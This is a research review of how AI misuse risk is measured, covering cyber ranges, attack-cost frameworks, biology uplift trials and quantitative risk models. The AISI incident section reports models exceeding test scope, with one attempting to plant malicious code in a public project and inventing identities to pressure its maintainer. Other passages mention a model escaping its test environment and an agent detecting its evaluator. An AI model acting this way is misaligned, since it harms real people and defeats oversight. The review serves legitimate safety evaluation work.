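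AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm.

Zero Energy fills only part of that gap. Its computers have automated protection, but there is no security team to investigate alarms or shut an attacker out. AISI also had to turn off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest updates. AISI now concludes that the two Astra models can compromise a simulated, hardened company network on their own. A real attacker would also have to overcome the models' safeguards, get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

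Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If each of 32 steps had a 3% chance of alerting a team that would then stop the attack, a model that always finished the undefended range would succeed only 38% of the time. Nobody knows the true chance of detection, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that avoiding detection is a relative weakness of the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual network-attack challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. A range without a security team could show the improvement in network attacks but miss the lack of progress in evasion.

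The NCSC said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK organisations' networks on their own. The lack of a security team in the test matters less for organisations that don't have one.

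AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off. Attackers can't simply turn off the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, but that protection may not last long. Haigh expects openly available models with similar cyber skills to appear during 2027, and people who run those models can do so without the developer's filters.

### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

Defenders can't tell from a completion rate which part of an attack has become easier. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to find this out by measuring the resources an attacker needs at each stage. They use a standard description of an attack in seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final aim, such as stealing data.

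Rodriguez and colleagues first looked at more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and chose seven typical patterns, including phishing, which uses deceptive messages. They then looked for bottlenecks in each pattern, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each stage costs. The last step is to test whether a model reduces that cost, for example by saving time, requiring less expertise or making it easier to attack many targets. They compare this to measuring inflation, because evaluators would track the cost of a fixed basket of attacks as models improve.

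Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 10 to write deceptive emails, 60 to find a software flaw and 30 to move through the network. A model that instantly writes perfect emails would save 10 hours, while one that only halves the time needed to find a flaw would save 30, even though its benchmark score may be much less impressive.

The framework also makes the cost figures from Zero Energy more useful. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would still spend less than $2,000 on computing for each success. But failed attempts can also expose the attacker's tools, warn other targets and lead to arrest, and the test includes none of these. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of attackers' costs are subjective and depend on the situation.

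The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11, including only 1 of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not yet provide breakthrough abilities. The newer range results have made that conclusion outdated, but the researchers' criticism of existing tests still applies. They found that evaluators concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected other stages of an attack, including evasion.

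### Whether attackers use what models can do

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues more broadly that benchmarks supply only part of a risk assessment, which has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and gives some evidence about frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works. Frequency also depends on whether the model saves attackers money, lets them attack more victims, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts the model and on whether it makes new kinds of attack possible or lets more people attack.

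Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although ChatGPT had been released in late 2022 and studies had shown that models write effective phishing emails. Another group's count fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails may therefore not have been what limited attackers. Some scammers may even make their messages unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark of persuasive writing would then measure the wrong skill. However, Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

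Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested models on 100 realistic requests for technical help. The models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate because the help gave attackers a limited advantage.

Later events make low adoption much less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* reported in 2026 that Google had disrupted the first attack campaign to exploit a previously unknown flaw with AI-developed code. In December 2026, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget linked an AI-powered hack to days of disruption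 to the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services.

These cases show that attackers are using AI, but not how much it helped them. "AI-assisted" could describe anything from a translated email to an attack that a model ran by itself. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about method therefore still holds. But their framework assumes that a person chooses to misuse a model, which nobody did in the Hugging Face attack or in a second incident that July.

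### When a test reaches real people

The second incident happened at AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted one of two cyber ranges. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to find out what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

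The 9 runs out of 43 aren't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the team stopped all the runs within an hour.

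CyberScoop noted that AISI distinguished the incident in its own test from a model escaping its isolated test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. A stronger barrier around the test would not have helped at AISI, because the testers had deliberately left the internet connection open. AISI noted that Anthropic had also reported a recent incident.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour. Zero Energy ran offline, with separate monitoring to keep the models within the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

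Isolating a test network from the internet makes the test less realistic. A human attacker can look up an unfamiliar system or download a tool, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do with internet access. An isolated network also contains no outsiders for the model to deceive, although attackers often get into real organisations by deceiving people.

Testers can recover some of that realism by simulating the outside world as well. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. However, a model may realise that the outside world is fake. An agent in an earlier AISI experiment worked out which organisation was testing it, despite measures to hide this. In the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

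## Checking scores against trials with people

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but an attacker would be a person using a model. An uplift trial measures the difference a model makes by giving similar people the same tasks and letting only some of them use it. Suppose 100 students each have a yeast culture that won't grow. Researchers pick 50 at random to use a model and the internet, and the other 50 use only the internet. If 30 students in the first group and 20 in the second revive their cultures, the model has raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, a factor of 1.5.

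The researchers assign students to groups at random because those who volunteer to use a model may be keener or better prepared than the rest. They let both groups use the internet because an attacker without a model would still have it. They should also define success in advance and keep whoever inspects the cultures from knowing which group they came from.

Few such trials exist. The two most informative ones came out in February 2026, and their results appear to conflict. In one, models helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer. In the other, models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a series of laboratory tasks.

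### The first trials, on written plans

Participants in early trials mostly had to write plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies since 2023, including a classroom exercise in which chatbots supplied relevant information. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have found the same information without a chatbot.

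*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of later trials and expressed them as an uplift ratio, the score of people with a model divided by the score of people without one. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The ratio was 0.94 for RAND's 2024 trial and 1.15 for OpenAI's, the two studies that Peppin and colleagues cited as finding no significant advantage. RAND's participants worked in 15 teams, with four to six teams in each condition, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Meta ran one trial on chemical and biological attack plans and another in which 62 of its own staff attempted a cybersecurity challenge. It reported no significant uplift in either and published no figures.

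Anthropic's trials in 2025 gave higher ratios. People drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. That result was significant, but the ratio of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. These ratios are not very stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in an earlier trial, reported in its system card, and 1.5 in the later one.

By 2025, two small trials had taken place in the laboratory, but both were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists one by Anthropic with eight people, which showed no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with two groups of five, in which the group with AI did somewhat better.

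### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as film, English and psychology answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. The researchers assigned them to work either with or without models. People with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

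Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. The number is actually an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, so the calculation is:

- odds without a model: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- odds with a model: 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219
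- accuracy with a model: 0.219 / (1 + 0.219) = 0.18

An accuracy of 18%, which is consistent with the researchers' own figure of "over 17%", means that models made the novices about 3.6 times as accurate, not 4.16 times. The gap between the odds ratio and the multiple of accuracy is much larger when people start from a higher score. If the novices had been right half the time without a model, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), both repeat 4.16 as if it were a multiple of accuracy.

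The gain varied widely between tasks:

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA-fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
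| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. This result is less certain than the novices' gain over working without models. The study used 60 questions from VCT, so the novices' score of 27.7% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Their lead over the experts was 5.5 points, which could easily be luck. Their lead over novices without models was more than 22 points, which is unlikely to be luck. The result for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test rests on only 40 questions. Since the same ten people answered all the written questions, a different ten might have done noticeably better or worse.

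Models alone often did better than novices with models. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored almost twice as high, so the novices must often have failed to get a correct answer that a model could give, or rejected it when they did. Most participants (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them, but novices have little to check it against. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When novices with models said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

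The exception was Long-Form Virology, a design task on which models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the method, so participants only had to read it and didn't have to find it. The models did not receive the paper. If this explanation is right, much of a model's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source, and the measured uplift depends on what the comparison group already has. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, and the models sometimes refused to help.

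Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle overall. In 89.6% of cases, participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, not on a count of refusals.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The second study came from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One of the study's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that models had high benchmark scores, but nobody knew at the time whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

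*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. After four hours of training in using models, 77 were randomly assigned to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

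Participants were given five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models the main steps in building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers chose materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

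Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, and a gap of one person is no evidence that models made people worse at the tasks.

Growing cells was the task on which models seemed to help most. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But these P values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit, and are not corrected for testing several tasks, so the results suggest that models help but do not firmly establish it.

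Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given their data and assumptions, there was a 95% probability that the true effect lay between making success moderately less likely and making it more than two and a half times as likely. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

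People with models also got further through the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. In a separate analysis of how far people got in each task, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%. Such partial progress could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

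### Could the laboratory trial have missed a large effect?

Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates, expecting 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. When few people in either group succeed, a trial needs many more participants to detect a difference.

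A standard approximation gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂:

n = [1.645 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.20, n is 78, almost exactly the size of each group in the trial. The trial therefore had a good chance of detecting an effect only if models at least tripled the completion rate, to about 20%. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate itself, they would have needed about 250 people in each group.

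So the trial does not show that models gave no help, but it is more informative about large effects. If models had raised the odds of completion by 4.16 times, as they did for accuracy in the computer study, about 23% of people with models would have finished the core sequence. The trial would have had almost a 90% chance of detecting that. Its small size can explain why it did not detect a modest benefit, but probably not why its result was so different from Zhang and colleagues' result.

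### Why the two studies came out differently

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't teach. The participants' opinions fit this. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, and a video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like.

The pattern of success and failure fits less well with the idea that hands-on skill is the barrier. Growing cells is supposed to be a classic example of such skill, because it requires sterile technique and a practised eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it without a model. They had much more trouble with assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assembling DNA requires careful bench work, but also choosing the right fragments and reagents, which takes knowledge and reasoning. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”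 Barrier*, from their own and their SecureBio colleagues' laboratory experience, that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. The cell results give that view some support, but very few participants completed the whole sequence, which is a reason not to take it too far.

Wrong advice better explains the trouble with DNA. Hong and colleagues found that models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with access to models asked for materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion after SecureBio and RAND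 analysed the participants' conversations with the models.

Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a set of DNA-cloning problems, but the models still gave people in a laboratory bad advice about cloning. Like the student with the yeast culture, a novice may not mention a detail that a benchmark question would supply.

It also means the result may not last. The SecureBio and RAND analysis found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including the right fragments and assembly method in a case where a mid-2025 model got both wrong. Repeating the trial with newer models could produce a very different result if bad advice was the main obstacle, but better advice would change less if the main obstacle was hands-on skill. Only a new trial can show which it was, because nobody in the original one had the better advice.

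How well people used the models may have mattered too. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of struggling cells might have been the quickest way to get useful advice. People who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but that comparison is hard to interpret because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help. Poor questioning can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the novices at the computer gained a lot even though they also got less out of the models than the models could do alone. Some of those novices had experience testing models or writing prompts, which may have given them an advantage over the laboratory group.

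The studies also measured different kinds of success. Each correct answer counted on the computer, but the main measure in the laboratory gave no credit to someone who grew cells and produced a virus but made one mistake in assembling DNA. Suppose a model raised a person's chance of success from 60% to 70% on each of two tasks but left it at 10% on a third. If the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all three would rise only from 3.6% to 4.9%, and a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss that gain. The strict measure is reasonable because an attacker must also complete every task, but it can hide progress that would matter as soon as a better model removed the remaining obstacle.

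*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* takes the two results to mean that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is the simplest reading, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks, scoring and length. To isolate the effect of physical work, researchers could have the same novices first choose the DNA fragments on paper and then try to assemble them at the bench, and count how many people with the right plan still failed.

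### Trials that nobody has published

Nobody seems to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models by the end of that year. Reflection's Beam trial covered only written plans, but Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

There also seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts as participants. Anthropic's 2024 trial with 30 experts, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists as finding no significant uplift, used questions rather than laboratory work. Experts have less to learn from a model than novices do, but Hong and colleagues point out that they can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. A wrong answer that wastes two weeks of a novice's time might waste only a few minutes of a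 trained biologist's. The largest absolute danger could come from helping someone who is already close to succeeding, which neither of the 2026 studies tested.

A repeat of the laboratory trial would leave out parts of an attack, even with better models and more experienced participants. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A high success rate would show that people could learn the individual skills, but not that they could set up a laboratory and complete a weapons project.

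### Should every leading model face an uplift trial?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift trials should be standard practice in AI safety. They point out that benchmarks leave out the user, and that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, usually stops once the harmful text appears. Neither method shows what a person could do with the text or could have done without it. They want developers to publish results for people alone, models alone and people with models. The models-alone results show whether people add anything or just pass on the model's answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often did worse than the models alone.

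They also argue that in a safety trial, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the reverse of the priority in most research. They therefore recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. A developer who wants to claim safety should show that any uplift is below a limit set in advance. Reporting no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial will often find none even when the uplift is real.

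Choosing the limit is the hard part. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example. By that standard, the laboratory trial was large enough, despite its reputation as underpowered. It had a better than 99% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33%. But a fivefold gain is a lot to tolerate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A regulator who found a smaller gain unacceptable would need a much larger trial to detect it.

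The uplift ratio can also mislead when the success rate without a model is high or close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio partly because it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways. But if people without a model already score 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the model is. If nobody without a model succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, but it could also be luck. If the true success rate without a model were 1%, a group of 76 people would have no successes almost half the time (0.99⁷⁶ = 0.47), and a single success in the group with the model would then produce an infinite ratio. Publishing both success rates alongside the ratio would prevent most misunderstandings.

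The most serious objection is that trials are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while it was running, and the researchers gave participants access to both. A developer that releases a model every few months can't wait for a trial like this each time.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, with a formula of the form

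U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. Developers would run a new trial only when the prediction passed a set limit, or as an occasional check. The idea is sensible, and it would reveal which benchmarks are worth running. But there are far too few trials to estimate the weights. The two 2026 studies also show that one formula would not be enough. They used many of the same mid-2025 models, with the same benchmark scores, yet the ratio was about 3.6 for accuracy on a computer and 0.8 for completing the core laboratory tasks. Researchers would need a separate formula for each kind of task, and for laboratory work they have one large trial to build it from.

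## Turning scores into an estimate of harm

A trial might show exactly how much a model helps novices, but a regulator would still need to know how many attacks to expect and how much damage they would do. To estimate the harm, analysts use a risk model, a calculation that combines the main factors the harm depends on.

### The basic calculation

The simplest version multiplies three terms:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

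*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research group SaferAI applies this to AI. The group calculates the number of attempts by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes in a year. It splits an attack into steps and estimates the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps will complete the next one. It does this once for attackers who get no useful help from AI and again for attackers with a model of a given ability. The difference between the two totals is the harm that AI adds.

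In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attack a company twice a year, and each success costs the victim $2 million. An attack has three steps. A group has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, then a 0.2 chance of taking control of it, then a 0.1 chance of stealing the data before anyone stops the theft. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%, so the 100 attempts lead on average to one success and $2 million of damage a year.

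Now suppose an AI model doubles the chance at the second step, to 0.4. If the third step stays at 0.1 for everyone who reaches it, the total chance doubles to 2% and the expected damage to $4 million.

But groups that need a model to take control of a network may be less skilled than those that don't, and so less likely to succeed at the last step. Of the 100 attempts, 50 get into the network. Ten of those would have passed the second step anyway, and the model gets another ten through. The first ten still have a 0.1 chance each at the last step, which gives one expected success. If the other ten have only a 0.02 chance each, they add 0.2. The expected number of successes then rises from 1 to only 1.2, and the expected damage rises to $2.4 million.

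The model adds $2 million of damage in the first case and $0.4 million in the second. A benchmark that perfectly measured its help with the second step would give the same score in both cases.

### From a score to one step

Someone has to decide how much a given score changes each step. No data link the two directly, so researchers ask experts.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this on one step of an attack on a large company. The attackers have already got in by deceiving an employee and must now create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the attackers' chance of success without an AI model at 25%.

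The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five that had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed if this were the hardest puzzle their model could solve. The experts wrote an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it.

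They thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else about the attack changed, the expected harm would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as high in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times as high in the second.

The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and both experts in the other gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real attacks involve many connected problems that a puzzle leaves out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

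All five experts had the same information about what the model could do, so a more precise score would not have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommend tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

The study was a small pilot. The estimates for the hardest puzzles come from five people, who had 15 minutes for each puzzle. Some of them said seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time. One expert instead lowered their estimate from 45% on the second puzzle to 40% on the third, because the third seemed more tedious than creative. A puzzle can take people a long time without requiring much skill that an attacker would need.

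### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025). They built nine risk models, for attacks ranging from amateurs' deceptive emails to espionage by a leading state. For the steps, they used a standard list of 14 attacker tactics and kept those whose failure would end the attack. They took the starting values from records of past attacks, and a specialist reviewed those values. To represent the AI model's ability, they used scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which contains 40 flaws in real software.

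The method takes a lot of experts' time. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, and revise them after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

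The total then has to reflect the experts' uncertainty. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each term from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert matters because someone who expects AI to help with one step often expects it to help with the others. Suppose one expert thinks a model would double all three chances in the invented example, raising the total from 1% to 8%, and another thinks it would change nothing. If the computer keeps each expert's answers together, half the results are 1% and half are 8%. If it mixes their answers, three-quarters of the results are 2% or 4%, which neither expert believes.

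With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others it came mainly from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because of the method. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the starting estimates, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

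Comparing the simulated experts with the human experts in the ransomware scenario gives some idea of how reliable the simulated ones are. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined the terms, the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates. The other eight results may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the humans were right. One of the human experts gave a value that was only a third of the no-AI figure, apparently without noticing.

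Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but think the results can help rank risks. The two decreases suggest that the simulated experts make larger errors in some scenarios than in others, which would make even the ranking doubtful. The newest AI models are much better at cyberattacks than those of October 2025, so the estimates for that date no longer describe current risk.

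### Forecasting an epidemic from a virology score

Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability and let them combine the steps in their heads. Williams, Righetti and colleagues did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

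The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then described 13 things that AI models might be able to do by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on VCT. Assuming a model could do this, the median expert's forecast for 2028 rose to 1.5%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This does not necessarily mean that the experts now put the risk at 1.5%.

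A later survey gives a reason for doubt. In August 2025, the organisers of the eight-week laboratory trial approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which then asked 77 experts and forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. The institute reports that their median forecast was again 0.3%, although a model had met the VCT condition months earlier. The new question counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people, and included laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

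The two medians come from different panels, so the match could be a coincidence. But when the first study asked experts to imagine the result in early 2026, those who expected it after 2030 may have pictured AI advancing much faster in every way. If AI reaches that score without those other changes, there is less reason to raise the forecast.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the later survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After participants learned that models gave no significant help in the trial, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

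The range of forecasts was noticeably narrower the second time, but this isn't strong evidence that they had become more accurate, because participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results. In the malware study, discussion also led people within each group to agree more, but the groups settled on two different answers.

### What no benchmark contains

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes the separate terms explicit for one kind of attack, in which a person or very small group without outside backing tries to start an epidemic. His risk model has six terms:

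| Term | Can tests of an AI model inform it? |
|---|---|
| Number of people with a given level of training | No |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Yes, especially trials with people |
| Share who could get the materials and avoid detection | Partly |
| Share who would try in a given year | No |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | Mostly no |
| Deaths if it does | Mostly no |

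Righetti considers what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped people produce workable attack plans. He estimates that, without further protections, the chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to 13%. The median estimates of 11 reviewers were somewhat lower, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

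Intent is especially hard to estimate. Righetti's figure for science graduates is 0.03 attempts per million people a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Among the evidence he compared to get it, past attempts to use chemical, biological and similar weapons suggested about 0.01, the rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate their presidents suggested about 0.1, and some people he surveyed gave figures as high as 100. Public records also miss plots that failed early or that the police never announced. They show about one incident involving ricin every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

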